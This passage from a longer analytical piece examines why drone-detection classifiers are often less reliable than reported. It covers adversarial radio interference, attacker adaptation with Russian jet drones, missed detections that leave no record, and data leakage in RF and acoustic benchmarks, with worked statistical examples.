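In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (December 2025), Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues measured an effect of radio interference on drone detection, though only a few metres from the antenna. They tested five detectors that turn radio signals into spectrograms and search them with image-recognition networks. The laboratory experiment took place in an office, with four types of DJI drone switched on but not flying. A separate transmitter sent interference designed to make the detectors miss one type, the Mavic 2 Zoom, while still detecting the other three.

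The table gives the range of miss rates across the five detectors.

| Distance | Mavic 2 Zoom, no interference | Mavic 2 Zoom, interference | Other drones, no interference | Other drones, interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4–3.9% | 71.5–100% | 2.3–14.7% | 2.9–6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2–5.2% | 90.7–100% | 1.7–9.4% | 3.7–16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3–9.6% | 87.5–100% | 1.1–12.3% | 3.3–18.3% |

In 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and distance, the detectors missed the targeted drone at least 99.5% of the time. They still picked up most signals from the other drones. An operator who tested such a system with one of the other drones would probably conclude that it was working, so the failure could go unnoticed.

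Gazit and colleagues describe their experiment as a proof of concept and list the office setting, the idle drones and the fixed distances among its limits. The target also stayed on one predetermined channel. A receiver at a real site, such as an airfield, has to detect moving drones over hundreds of metres or more, amid changing reflections, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect would remain under those conditions. It also didn't include a radar or a camera, which this interference was not designed to affect. It does show that a miss rate of a few per cent on undisturbed signals is almost useless for predicting the miss rate under deliberate interference.

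### Making the change expensive

In the game, the attacker gives up when no change that works is worth making. Defenders can try to bring that about by relying on features that are hard to change. The words in an email are easy to change, but a drone has to stay in the air, carry its load and get power, and each of these leaves traces.

Russia's jet drones are faster than its propeller drones, but they are harder to build, burn more fuel and need stronger airframes. Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience told the Kyiv Independent that their expense and complexity led to a fall in the total number of drones launched, from nearly 7,500 in May to fewer than 5,000 in July. The engines also run hot. In NV's *Massive thermal footprint leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors*, a veteran drone operator says this makes the drones prime targets for interceptors with infrared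 sensors. That is one practitioner's opinion, but it fits the physics, since hotter objects emit more infrared radiation.

So a change that makes a drone harder for one sensor to detect may make it easier for another. Suppose a site adds an infrared camera to the hypothetical detector, which is a microphone. The camera detects 60% of the old type of drone and 85% of the new one. If an alarm from either sensor counts as a detection and their misses are independent, the detection rates are as follows.

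| | Old type | New type |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Infrared camera | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Either | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Detection stays between 0.91 and 0.96 whatever mix of these two drone types the attacker sends. The two sensors together also raise more false alarms, for the reasons given in the section on rare drones, and a third type of drone might be both cool and quiet. But a drone that evades both sensors is harder to design than one that evades only the microphone. NSATU similarly recommends linking the acoustic networks with radar.

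Gazit and colleagues suggest two defenses against deliberate interference but tested neither. One is adversarial training, which means training on examples of the attack, and the other is software that looks for abnormal radio activity. Adversarial training is vulnerable to the problem in the spam game, because it prepares the classifier for the attacks in its training set and the attacker can switch to others.

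### How quickly an update has to arrive

Defenders eventually have to retrain the classifier. They must first notice that a new type of drone exists, then collect recordings, label them, train and test a new version, and install it on the sensors. Labelling can be slow. In June 2026, the head of a Ukrainian defence-industry association told Janes that it was difficult to tell which jet variant a drone was unless someone had shot it down; his side was still collecting data.

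What matters is how long this takes compared with the attacker's own cycle. Suppose an attacker brings out a new type every A days and switches to it at once, and an update takes U days. Detection is 0.40 until the update arrives and 0.90 afterwards, so as long as U is no greater than A,

average detection = 0.90 − 0.50 × U / A.

If A is 90 days and U is 30, the average is 0.73. Halving U to 15 days raises it to 0.82. If U is 30 days and the attacker introduces a new type every 30 days, each update arrives just as it becomes useless, and the average stays at 0.40.

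Real attackers rarely switch at once, because factories need time. That delay is the defender's best opportunity to update the detector. If the update is ready while the new type is still 5% of the traffic, overall detection never drops below 0.875. The time available runs from the first sighting to the surge. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) puts the number of jets at around 350 in June and 1,500 in July, so the surge took about a month. The warning period was much longer, because air defences had already recorded jets in 2025.

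Accounts differ on how well Ukraine used that period. An engineer on one of its interceptor programmes told the Kyiv Independent that the slow introduction of jets had given developers warning, and that his team already had fast enough prototypes. Harasym and colleagues blame political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change. Both accounts may be right, because protecting a city takes thousands of interceptors, and developers can have prototypes ready before anyone orders that many.

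No public source gives the time the acoustic networks take to go from a first recording to an installed update, so the only available comparison is with interceptors. Ukraine's commander-in-chief warned on 4 June that Russia planned to make half its strike drones jet-powered. The first jet-powered interceptor entered service on 21 August, eleven weeks later and after the surge had begun. The defence then recovered much of its lost effectiveness within a few months. The interception rate for jets was about 55% in September. NV's *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* reports a rate of 82% during attacks on 7 October, and *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) gives about 80% for early December.

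Updating software should be quicker than developing a new aircraft, provided the recordings exist. But Russia also kept changing its drones. By August it had stopped building its first jet model, the Geran-3, in favour of the Geran-4 and Geran-5. On 9 November, Ukrainian military intelligence reported an upgraded Geran-5 capable of up to 1,000 kilometres an hour, according to NV's *Russian Geran-5 drone operates like miniature cruise missile*. These are the dates when Ukraine reported each change, which may be well after Russia introduced it. Even so, they suggest that a defender who updates every three or four months would be training on outdated drones.

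Attackers can also return to older types of drone. Harasym and colleagues noted in October that attacks by conventional drones had recently increased again. A classifier retrained only on jet drones, without safeguards against forgetting, would have been worse at detecting propeller drones just as their numbers rose.

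## Why missed drones often leave no record

Any drones missing from Ukraine's launch count make its interception rates look too high. If Ukraine shot down 77 of 100 recorded jet drones while another 10 passed unseen, the true rate was 70%.

An operator can check an alarm by pointing a camera at the spot or sending a patrol, but nothing prompts anyone to look for a drone the detector missed. A miss is usually discovered only if the drone does damage, another sensor records it or somebody finds the wreck. An Army investigation found that US defences had failed to detect an Iranian drone before it hit a logistics headquarters in Kuwait, killing six Americans and wounding 30, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Army review finds drone went undetected before deadly strike on U.S. troops* (2026). A drone that had only photographed the building and flown home would probably have prompted no investigation.

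### Labels that exist only for alarms

Suppose a detector forms 10,000 tracks in a month and raises an alarm on 100 of them. Guards check every alarm and find 80 drones. Nobody checks the other 9,900 tracks. The table shows three situations that would produce this record.

| | Few misses | Many misses | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, drone | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Alarm, no drone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
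| No alarm, drone | 5 | 80 | 720 |
| No alarm, no drone | 9,895 | 9,820 | 9,180 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.22% |
| Detection rate | 94% | 50% | 10% |

The guards' log is enough to calculate the precision and to estimate the false-alarm rate closely, but not to estimate the detection rate, which could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all 9,900 unchecked tracks were drones, to 100%. Checking the alarms more carefully would not narrow that range. Someone would have to check a sample of the tracks that raised no alarm, and even that would leave out drones the radar never tracked.

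Retraining on such labels can make the detector worse. In the middle column, suppose the 160 drones were 80 propeller drones, of which the detector caught 75, and 80 jets, of which it caught 5. Jets make up 6% of the confirmed drone examples, although they were half of the drones. If the engineers also use the silent tracks as drone-free examples, 75 jets enter the training set with the label "no drone" and only 5 with the label "drone". The retrained network will probably give jets even lower scores, so the guards will confirm fewer of them the following month. A test on the same labels would miss the problem because, according to those labels, the original detector caught all 80 drones.

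### Estimating what two sensors both missed

A second sensor reveals some of the drones that the first one missed. Under certain assumptions, analysts can also use the overlap between the two logs to estimate how many drones both sensors missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose sensor A logs 60 drones in a month, sensor B logs 50, and 40 appear in both logs. B therefore detected 40 of A's 60 drones, or two-thirds. If B also detects two-thirds of all drones, its 50 are two-thirds of the total, which must be 75. In general,

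estimated total = A's count × B's count / count in both = 60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

The logs together contain 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different drones, so the estimate implies that both sensors missed 5.

The calculation assumes that the sensors' misses are independent. Suppose another 75 drones cross the site and neither sensor can detect them. The logs stay the same and the estimate is still 75, but the real total is 150, and 80 of those drones appear in neither log.

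The estimate is also too low when the sensors catch a few of the difficult drones. Suppose there are 100 easy drones, which each sensor detects with probability 0.9, and 100 difficult ones, which each sensor detects with probability 0.1. Within each group, the two sensors' misses are independent. Each sensor logs about 90 + 10 = 100 drones, and about 81 + 1 = 82 appear in both logs. The estimated total is 122, which implies that both sensors missed 4 drones, but they actually missed about 1 + 81 = 82.

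If a and b are the two sensors' detection probabilities for a given drone, the estimate comes to roughly

true total × mean(a) × mean(b) / (mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b)).

The covariance, cov(a, b), is positive when the drones that are hard for one sensor to detect tend to be hard for the other, as distant ones usually are. Sensors with opposite weaknesses cause a smaller error in the other direction, making the estimate too high. For the microphone and infrared camera in the last section, 100 drones of each type would give an estimate of 214 instead of the true 200.

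False alarms also raise the estimate. If 10 of A's 60 entries were really birds, the calculation should have been 50 × 50 / 40, or about 63. A site's false alarms could therefore happen to offset a blind spot that both sensors share, which would make the total believable.

### Looking for trouble in unlabelled data

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for signs of failure in the data that a classifier processes anyway. One approach compares recent inputs with older ones. For a single feature, such as loudness, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates

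D = the largest gap between F_old(z) and F_new(z) over all values z,

where F(z) is the share of inputs with a value of z or less. If 30% of the old recordings and 55% of the new ones are quieter than some level, D is at least 0.25. The monitor gives a warning when D is larger than chance would normally produce.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several versions of this approach on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the test sets in ways such as adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class, and recorded how often each method detected the change. One method ran the test on every pixel, and another ran it on the classifier's softmax scores, which amounts to tracking the classifier's confidence.

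| Number of new images | Shifts noticed from pixels | Shifts noticed from scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 36% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 79% |

Tracking the scores worked better at every sample size, but it needed many images to detect shifts that affected only a few of them. With 1,000 images, it detected 84% of shifts that altered every image and 54% of those that altered a tenth of the images.

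Drones are far rarer than one input in ten. At the hypothetical one-microphone site described earlier, they are audible for only 0.023% of the month. If every drone switched to a new engine and nothing else changed, D could be at most 0.00023 for any feature. The usual cut-off for a warning is about 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the number of independent inputs in each sample. To reach it, the monitor would need about 69 million seconds of sound from before the switch and the same amount from after it, or more than two years of each.

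Harmless changes can also set off warnings. Rabanser and colleagues' tests detected a shift between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, apparently because the sixes had slightly different shapes. Their follow-up check suggested that the shift did no damage. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that the shifts such methods find may not affect performance. At an airfield, the first snow would probably trigger a warning whether or not the detector was missing more drones.

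*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor meant to ignore harmless shifts in the data. It checks for disagreement between models, on the theory that models which agree on familiar data will disagree where their predictions become unreliable. The paper reports that the monitor needed careful tuning and that its detection rate varied from run to run. Models can also agree on a wrong answer, as the networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments often did when they were trained on the same images.

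Tracking classifier scores can also miss drones, because classifiers can be overconfident about unfamiliar objects. When a classifier confidently mistakes a drone for a bird, the score doesn't stand out from the many other confident bird scores.

Some changes are invisible to any monitor that uses only inputs. Suppose an attacker buys the same quadcopter as a local surveyor and replaces the surveyor's flights one for one. The sensors receive the same signals as before, but the label "authorised" is now wrong. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that if the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic calculated from them.

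### Turning confidence into an accuracy estimate

A more ambitious approach uses the scores to estimate how many drones the detector missed. This requires calibrated scores, meaning that 90% of tracks with a drone score of 0.9 are drones. Adding up the scores then gives the expected number of drones.

Suppose 100 tracks trigger an alarm with a score of 0.95 each, and 10,000 trigger no alarm with a score of 0.001 each. The expected number of drones is 95 among the tracks with alarms and 10 among those without, so the estimated detection rate is 95/105, or about 90%. Then 95 drones of a new type fly past and score 0.001 each, which adds about 0.1 to the expected number of misses. The estimate stays at about 90%, while the true detection rate falls to 95/200, or about 48%.

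*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that methods without any labels depend on assumptions about calibration, and proposes correcting the model's guesses with a small number of true labels. The basic correction is

corrected estimate = average guess over all inputs + average of (truth − guess) over the labelled sample.

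In the example, the average guess is that 0.1% of the silent tracks are drones. If an analyst labels 500 silent tracks at random and finds 5 drones, or 1%, the correction adds 0.9 percentage points, and the estimated number of misses rises from 10 to about 101. With so few drones in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from 33 to 234, which puts the detection rate between 29% and 74%.

An analyst who can label only a few tracks can get a more accurate estimate by choosing which ones to label. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli (2026) divides cases into groups, samples some cases more heavily than others and reweights the results to keep the estimate unbiased. This reduced the error for a given number of labels, though Marsigli warns that a very poor choice of which cases to favour may limit the benefit. An analyst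 could easily make that mistake with drones that the classifier confidently labels as birds, because their scores give no reason to sample them more heavily.

These corrections also work only if someone can label a silent track afterwards. An analyst can replay a sound recording, but a stored radar echo from an object that nobody filmed may never get a reliable label.

### Flying known drones as a check

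Defenders can create ground truth by flying their own GPS-equipped drones past the detector and logging each miss, as in radar trials. Flying at random times without telling the operators also tests whether anyone responds.

Suppose a site makes 20 such flights a month and its detector normally catches 90% of them. The team orders an inspection whenever the detector catches 14 or fewer in a month. This would cause a needless inspection in about 1% of months. If a software update or a new building cut the detection rate to 60%, the first full month of flights would have an 87% chance of triggering an inspection. Showing that a detector rarely misses takes many more flights. Even if it caught 30 out of 30, its miss rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

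The results apply only to the kinds of drone, route and weather in the tests. A defender can fly a shop-bought quadcopter every week but is unlikely to own a Russian jet drone. The microphone in the last section caught 90% of the old type of drone and 40% of the new one. Tests with the old type would keep showing 90% however many new drones the attacker sent. Captured drones and replicas help, but somebody has to capture or study the new type first. Defenders can also check their detectors against legal drones that broadcast their identity, with little extra effort, though the pilots of those drones have no reason to hide.

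### Reconstructing the New Jersey sightings

When a drone doesn't belong to the defender, investigators have to work out afterwards what was in the sky. In late 2024, thousands of people reported mysterious drones over New Jersey. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the Ongoing Response to Reported Drone Sightings* (2024), an FBI official said that about 5,000 tips had produced fewer than 100 leads worth investigating. Sightings were concentrated along the approach routes to the region's three large airports, which suggested that many witnesses had seen ordinary planes. AP (2024) reported that, two days after the call, federal authorities said the sightings also included legal commercial, hobby and police drones.

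Flight logs explained several cases. Reason's *Newly Released Documents Show What the Feds Knew* describes slides in which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) matched sightings to aircraft. Witnesses in the town of Clinton reported a drone spraying grey mist. The TSA identified it with "high confidence" as a small propeller plane with condensation at its wing tips.

Another case is harder to resolve. On 26 November, firefighters warned a medical helicopter away from a landing site because they believed drones were nearby. The TSA attributed the sighting to three commercial aircraft that seemed to hover because they were flying straight towards the observers as they approached a local airfield. But a police report in The War Zone's *What Cops Saw Chasing Down New Jersey Drones* describes three drones, then several more, and finally three or four that appeared to follow the helicopter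 to another landing site. The three planes the TSA identified don't obviously account for the additional lights, though other planes might.

The sensor evidence was also inconclusive. On the White House call, a Department of Homeland Security official said that no electronic detections had confirmed the visual reports and that a specialised radar and camera had found nothing unusual. But a police report from 3 December describes unidentified radar targets near Trenton-Mercer Airport, one moving at 150 knots. An air traffic controller thought they were drones, although that speed fits a light aircraft better than a quadcopter.

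The absence of an alert is stronger evidence that no drone is present when the detector has a higher detection rate. If there is a 50% chance that a drone is present, getting no alert from a detector that catches 90% of drones lowers that chance to 9%, while getting none from a detector that catches 40% lowers it only to 38%. The officials gave no detection rate for the equipment in New Jersey.

The military sightings also remain unexplained. A Defense Department official confirmed drones over two bases, Picatinny Arsenal and Naval Weapons Station Earle, based on sightings by trained security staff. When asked about the purpose of the flights, the official said "we simply don't know". Picatinny later counted 11 confirmed incursions and six unconfirmed ones, according to The War Zone's *FBI's New Jersey Drone Scare Investigation Has No Suspects*. By January 2025, the FBI had neither identified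 a suspect nor recovered a drone. The new administration then announced that the FAA had approved the New Jersey drones for research and other purposes, which is hard to reconcile with incursions over an Army base.

Later reports have the same problem. On 9 February 2026, a contractor at the Three Mile Island nuclear site in Pennsylvania reported a drone overhead for four or five minutes. According to the incident log of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, neither the site's guards nor the state police saw a drone, and the case is unresolved. The site notified the police almost two hours after the report, so their failure to see a drone is weak evidence that there was none. In December 2026, residents of New Jersey, Maryland and Pennsylvania again reported mystery drones, according to IBTimes UK's *Residents Across New Jersey, Maryland and Pennsylvania Report Mystery Drones* (2026).

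### How many European sightings were drones?

The Dutch newspaper Trouw reviewed about 60 reported sightings in 11 European countries between August and November 2025. The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025) summarises the results as follows.

| Finding | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed Russian drone | 4 |
| Hobby or tourist drone | 3 |
| Something other than a drone | 11 |
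| No evidence to confirm a drone | 40 |

Seven of these 58 reports, or 12%, involved a confirmed drone. If all 40 unverified reports also involved drones, the share would be 81%. We can't tell from these counts where the true share falls between 12% and 81%, and they don't include drones that nobody reported.

How investigators confirmed the Russian drones also affects the count. NATO aircraft had shot the drones down, or investigators had identified them from debris. A drone that returned to its operator would probably have been among the 40 unverified reports, alongside misidentified stars and planes.

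Official totals often don't separate confirmed drones from other reports. Germany's air navigation service recorded 192 drone-related disturbances at airports by November 2025, compared with 141 the year before (Euronews, 2025). The rise could reflect more drones, more attentive witnesses or both. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office registered more than 1,000 suspicious drone flights in 2025 (DW, 2025). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) covers the period since the start of 2025 and describes its tally as a likely undercount, partly because the authorities did not always say how many aircraft had crossed the border.

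Copenhagen Airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 after people saw objects in its airspace, and other Danish airports and a fighter base soon did the same. The police interviewed witnesses, reviewed video and examined technical data on air and ship traffic (B.T., *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning*, 2026). After nine months, they could neither confirm nor rule out drones at Copenhagen Airport (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*, 2026). Eight of the country's 12 police districts had reached conclusions by then, and none could establish that illegal drones had been flying (B.T., *Medie*, 2026).

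The Danish armed forces, however, concluded from soldiers' observations and technical information that drones had flown over military sites several times that month. Both findings can be right, because they concern different places and the police were looking for evidence of a crime. An engineer training a classifier on sensor recordings from that September would have no label for the airport, and the labels for the military sites would rest partly on what soldiers thought they saw.

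## Why test scores can exceed performance in the field

Operational sightings rarely come with reliable labels, so developers usually test classifiers on recordings of drones they flew themselves, where they know what produced each signal. But a recording also captures the receiver's settings, the weather and nearby Wi-Fi, and in a poorly designed test a classifier can score well by recognising those instead of the drone.

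### Recognising the recording instead of the drone

Suppose an engineer records a Bebop drone's radio signals for a minute on Monday and an AR drone's for a minute on Tuesday, then cuts both recordings into one-second segments. The engineer shuffles the 120 segments, trains a classifier on 96 and tests it on the other 24. A router near the receiver was busy on Monday and off on Tuesday, so the classifier can score 100% by treating router traffic as the sign of a Bebop. That classifier would mistake an AR drone for a Bebop on Wednesday if the router was busy again.

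Data leakage occurs when the training and test data share information that makes the test score too high. Shuffling segments of recordings before splitting them into training and test sets causes leakage, because nearly every test segment then has neighbours from the same minute in the training set. Grouped evaluation avoids this by holding out whole recordings, so that no recording supplies both training and test data. It requires at least two recordings of each drone type, so that one remains for training when the other is held out.

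Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, built a mathematical model of the effect. Each segment is a list of d numbers, or features. A segment x from recording r of drone type y is

x = m_y + ν_r + ε.

Here m_y is the average for the drone type. The shift ν_r is random but constant within a recording, like the router's traffic. The noise ε is drawn anew for each segment, with standard deviation σ. The two drone types differ only in the first feature, where their averages differ by Δ. The recording's shift affects only the other d − 1 features, with standard deviation λ. Those features reveal which recording a segment came from but carry no information about the drone in a new recording.

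The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach on a new recording is

Φ(Δ / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Shulman set this ceiling at about 0.65, which takes a Δ of about 0.77 when σ is 1. The formula doesn't contain λ, so stronger shifts leave the ceiling where it is.

They do make the shuffled test easier. When λ is much larger than σ, the segments of each recording form a tight cluster, far from the others. With R recordings of each type there are 2R clusters, and the classifier only has to find a boundary with all the AR clusters on one side and all the Bebop clusters on the other. Cover's theorem, a result from 1965, gives the chance that a flat boundary through the origin can do this. For N points in p dimensions, with no accidental alignments, it is

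C(N, p) = 2^(1−N) × (sum of "N − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to p − 1).

In this model N is 2R and p is d − 1. If N is no larger than p, the chance is 1. A boundary then exists for any labelling, even one that somebody assigned by tossing a coin. Shulman derives a warning sign from this: if

2R ≲ d,

meaning that the recordings are fewer than the features or roughly as many, a classifier can memorise which recording has which label, and the shuffled score approaches 1 however hard the real task is.

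Shulman says the chance of a flat boundary collapses once 2R passes d, but the formula gives a slower decline. With 20 features, the chance is 86% at 16 recordings per type and 50% at 19, and falls below 0.1% at 32. Classifiers that can draw curved or stepped boundaries can keep memorising beyond that point.

### A simulated test with a known answer

Shulman then simulated data from the model, with 20 features, eight recordings of each type and 50 segments per recording. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the share of each type that the classifier gets right, averaged across the types. Guessing scores 0.5. Each figure is an average over ten simulated datasets.

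| Strength of the recording's shift (λ) | Random forest, segments shuffled | Random forest, recordings held out | Logistic regression, recordings held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.589 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 | 0.574 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 | 0.584 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 0.571 |

Without a shift, the forest's shuffled and grouped scores are nearly the same. At the strongest shift, the shuffled score is perfect, but the grouped score is no better than guessing.

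The gap of about 0.51 in the bottom row has two causes. The shuffled score is 0.35 above the ceiling of 0.65, and all of that excess is inflation. The forest's real performance is also 0.16 below the ceiling, because it learned to recognise recordings and made little use of the one feature that would have helped. Grouped evaluation reveals this loss but doesn't correct it. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, retained a little of the useful signal.

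Collecting more recordings did little to stop the shuffled test from overstating performance. With λ at 2, going from two recordings per type to 32 lowered the shuffled score only from 0.999 to 0.972, while the grouped score was 0.495 with two recordings and 0.543 with 32. An engineer who saw only the shuffled scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Eight real recordings

For real data, Shulman used DroneRF, a public collection of radio recordings of three drones (the AR, Bebop and Phantom) and of background without a drone. *Robust Low-Cost Drone Detection and Classification in Low SNR Environments* (Glüge, Nyfeler and colleagues, 2024) lists three papers that reported 99.7% to 100% accuracy in detecting whether a drone was present in DroneRF recordings.

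Two receivers had captured the lower and upper halves of the radio band at the same time, so Shulman counted the two captures of each flight as one recording. That left four recordings of the AR, four of the Bebop, one of the Phantom and one of the background. Only the AR and Bebop had enough recordings for a grouped test of identification. Shulman held out each of their eight recordings in turn, pooled the predictions and calculated an F1 score for each type. The average of the two scores fell from 0.742 with shuffled segments to 0.455 with held-out recordings. Guessing would give about 0.5.

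The training split can explain a score slightly below chance. Holding out an AR recording leaves three AR recordings and four Bebop recordings for training, so a classifier that has learned nothing useful will tend to wrongly label the held-out recording as Bebop.

The paper's 95% interval for the grouped score, 0.439 to 0.470, is too narrow for a result based on only eight recordings. Shulman calculated it by resampling individual predictions, which treats segments of one recording as independent. A separate breakdown in the same paper, also with whole recordings held out, gave 0.524, well outside that interval. Both scores are close to guessing, so the conclusion still holds, but their second decimal place is not very reliable.

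The score fell from 0.739 with shuffled segments to 0.527 when Shulman held out whole files. Treating the two halves of the radio band as one recording lowered it only slightly further, to 0.524. Nearly all the inflation therefore came from segments of the same file appearing in both training and testing.

The theory fits the result less closely than the simulation does. For eight recordings and around 20 features, it predicts almost perfect memorisation, but the shuffled score was only 0.74. Shulman considers this consistent with the theory. A likely explanation is that the recordings weren't very easy to tell apart using these features, which corresponds to a small λ. The result also doesn't show that the two drones send indistinguishable signals, since a different classifier with more recordings might separate them well.

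For detection, the area under the ROC curve fell only slightly, from 0.985 to 0.978. But DroneRF has a single background recording, so Shulman had to use it in both the training and the test data. The score may be high because a drone's transmitter is easy to notice, or because the classifier recognised that one recording. It is impossible to tell which from DroneRF, and the same doubt applies to the near-perfect detection results in the three earlier papers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate went from 76% to 72%, but it varied so much between test rounds (a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points) that the change is uninformative.

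Shulman recommends publishing shuffled and grouped scores side by side, and treating identification claims as unsupported when 2R ≲ d, where R is the number of recordings of each drone and d is the number of input values per example. The first recommendation is easy to follow if each example can be traced to its recording, but Shulman mentions a widely used benchmark that comes as ready-cut segments with no record of which recording each came from. The second is hard to apply to neural networks. Glüge and colleagues' networks take in about two million values per example, so the rule, taken literally, would require about a million recordings of each drone.

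### A smaller gap for sound

Shulman's acoustic study found the same kind of leak with a smaller effect. Its 1,332 drone files came from only 257 recording sessions. Shulman compared a test that held out individual files with one that held out whole sessions for drone sounds and whole source clips or speakers for other sounds. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | Files held out | Sessions and sources held out |
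|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.937 | 0.875 |
| Convolutional network | 0.979 | 0.968 |

The forest's miss rate nearly doubled, from 6.3% to 12.5%, although its detection rate fell by only 6.2 percentage points. The network's miss rate rose from 2.1% to 3.2%, which could be due to chance because the margin of error on its corrected detection rate is 3.7 percentage points.

There are three reasons to expect a smaller drop than on DroneRF. The classifier trained on hundreds of sessions instead of eight recordings. Telling a rotor from speech or household noise is easy, so the true score was high and had little room to be inflated. Holding out files had already removed part of the leak. A test with shuffled clips might have shown a larger gap, but the study doesn't report such a test.

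Even a correctly grouped score measures performance only on new recordings much like the training ones. The microphones, the sites and often the individual drones stay the same. This is one reason the thermal detectors described earlier could do far worse on other collections. The tests that took their unknown drones from the same radio collection as the known ones have a similar weakness.

### Flights count for more than seconds

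Leakage makes a score too high. Cutting recordings into segments also makes the score look more certain than it is, and grouped evaluation alone doesn't fix this. If a detector misses a drone because the drone is in front of a warm wall, it will probably miss it in the next second too, so sixty such misses amount to one piece of evidence.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent examples a test contains:

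effective sample size = n / (1 + (s − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of segments, s is the number in each recording, and ρ is the correlation between errors on segments of the same recording. Suppose a team makes 30 one-minute flights and scores each second, for 1,800 segments. If ρ is 0, they have 1,800 independent examples. At 0.1 they have about 260, at 0.5 about 59, and at 1 only 30.

Shulman's simulation suggests that the worst case, in which each recording is entirely right or entirely wrong, can be realistic. With two recordings per type and λ at 2, each dataset had 200 segments. The average over ten datasets would have had a margin of about ±0.02 if the segments' errors had been independent, and about ±0.16 in the worst case. The margin in the radio study was ±0.13, much closer to the worst case.

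For rare misses, the number of flights sets a hard limit on what a test can show. If a detector misses a share m of flights, the chance that it catches all of n independent flights is (1 − m)^n. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the m that makes this chance 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 30 flights without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is almost 10%, as mentioned in the last section. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes 299 flights without a miss, or 473 if the team plans to allow one miss.

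These numbers apply to one kind of drone in one set of conditions. Testing four drone types in three kinds of weather, with 299 flights for each of the 12 combinations, would take 3,588 flights, or about six months at 20 flights a day. Thirty flights along the same route on one afternoon also aren't fully independent, because they share the light, the wind and the individual aircraft.

Small tests can also produce impressive results by chance. A detector that misses 5% of flights has a 21% chance of catching 30 out of 30. If 20 companies with such detectors each ran that test, about four could advertise a perfect score. Savage (2023) reports that several companies claimed detection rates of 90% or 95%. Reliably telling a 90% detector from a 95% one would take more than 400 separate test flights for each.

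Estimating a false-alarm rate requires many hours of observation rather than many drone flights. A detector that raises no false alarms during four eight-hour days of testing could still average about two a day in continuous use, at the same 95% confidence level.

### From the laboratory to a lakeside

Glüge and colleagues trained a radio detector on recorded data and then tested it outdoors. They recorded transmitters in an echo-free chamber, mixed the signals with noise and trained four networks to recognise six kinds of drone or remote control, plus noise. On the development data, balanced accuracy was between 0.93 and 0.94.

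They then set up the receiver on the shore of Lake Zurich and carried the transmitters on a 2.5-metre pole along a wooden walkway, stopping at four distances from 110 to 670 metres. Balanced accuracy fell to between 0.79 and 0.81, so errors roughly tripled, even though the development data included much noisier signals than the team thinks it met at the lake.

The team had split its segments at random, so leakage may have raised the first score, but the change from chamber to lakeside could also explain the gap. The choice of segments may also have mattered. Drone transmitters send short bursts with pauses between them, and the team had kept only segments that contained at least part of a burst. A receiver in the field also has to classify the pauses. The team's previous system, which used 1.2-millisecond segments, switched between "drone" and "noise" as the bursts came and went. The team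 lengthened the segments to about 75 milliseconds to try to prevent this.

Ground truth can be uncertain in outdoor tests. When Glüge and colleagues turned off their own transmitters and pointed the antenna across the lake, the simplest network labelled 45% of the segments as drones, compared with 8% when the antenna was turned sideways. They had assumed that nobody else was flying a drone, but they suggest that one may have been in the air on the far side of the lake, in which case some of the detections counted as false alarms were correct.

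Even this test was easier than real use, because nobody hid the transmitters and the team chose types that the networks had been trained to recognize. The table compares the settings in which people usually test detectors.

| | Public benchmark | Scripted field trial | Operational use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the drones | The makers of the collection | The organisers or the company being tested | Whoever flies there, including attackers |
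| Are operators forewarned? | No operator takes part, but developers can study the data for years | They know the dates and often the types of drone | Rarely |
| How do people know what was flying? | Labels from the recording session | GPS loggers on the drones | Often they don't |
| What becomes public | Scores and usually the data | Usually the method, sometimes the results | Incidents, but hardly any detection rates |

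Operational records are sparse partly because few sites have detectors. De Cubber, Doroftei and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*, reviewed more than 200 drone incidents in Europe and found signs of a working detection system in only 5% of them, or around ten cases across different places and equipment.

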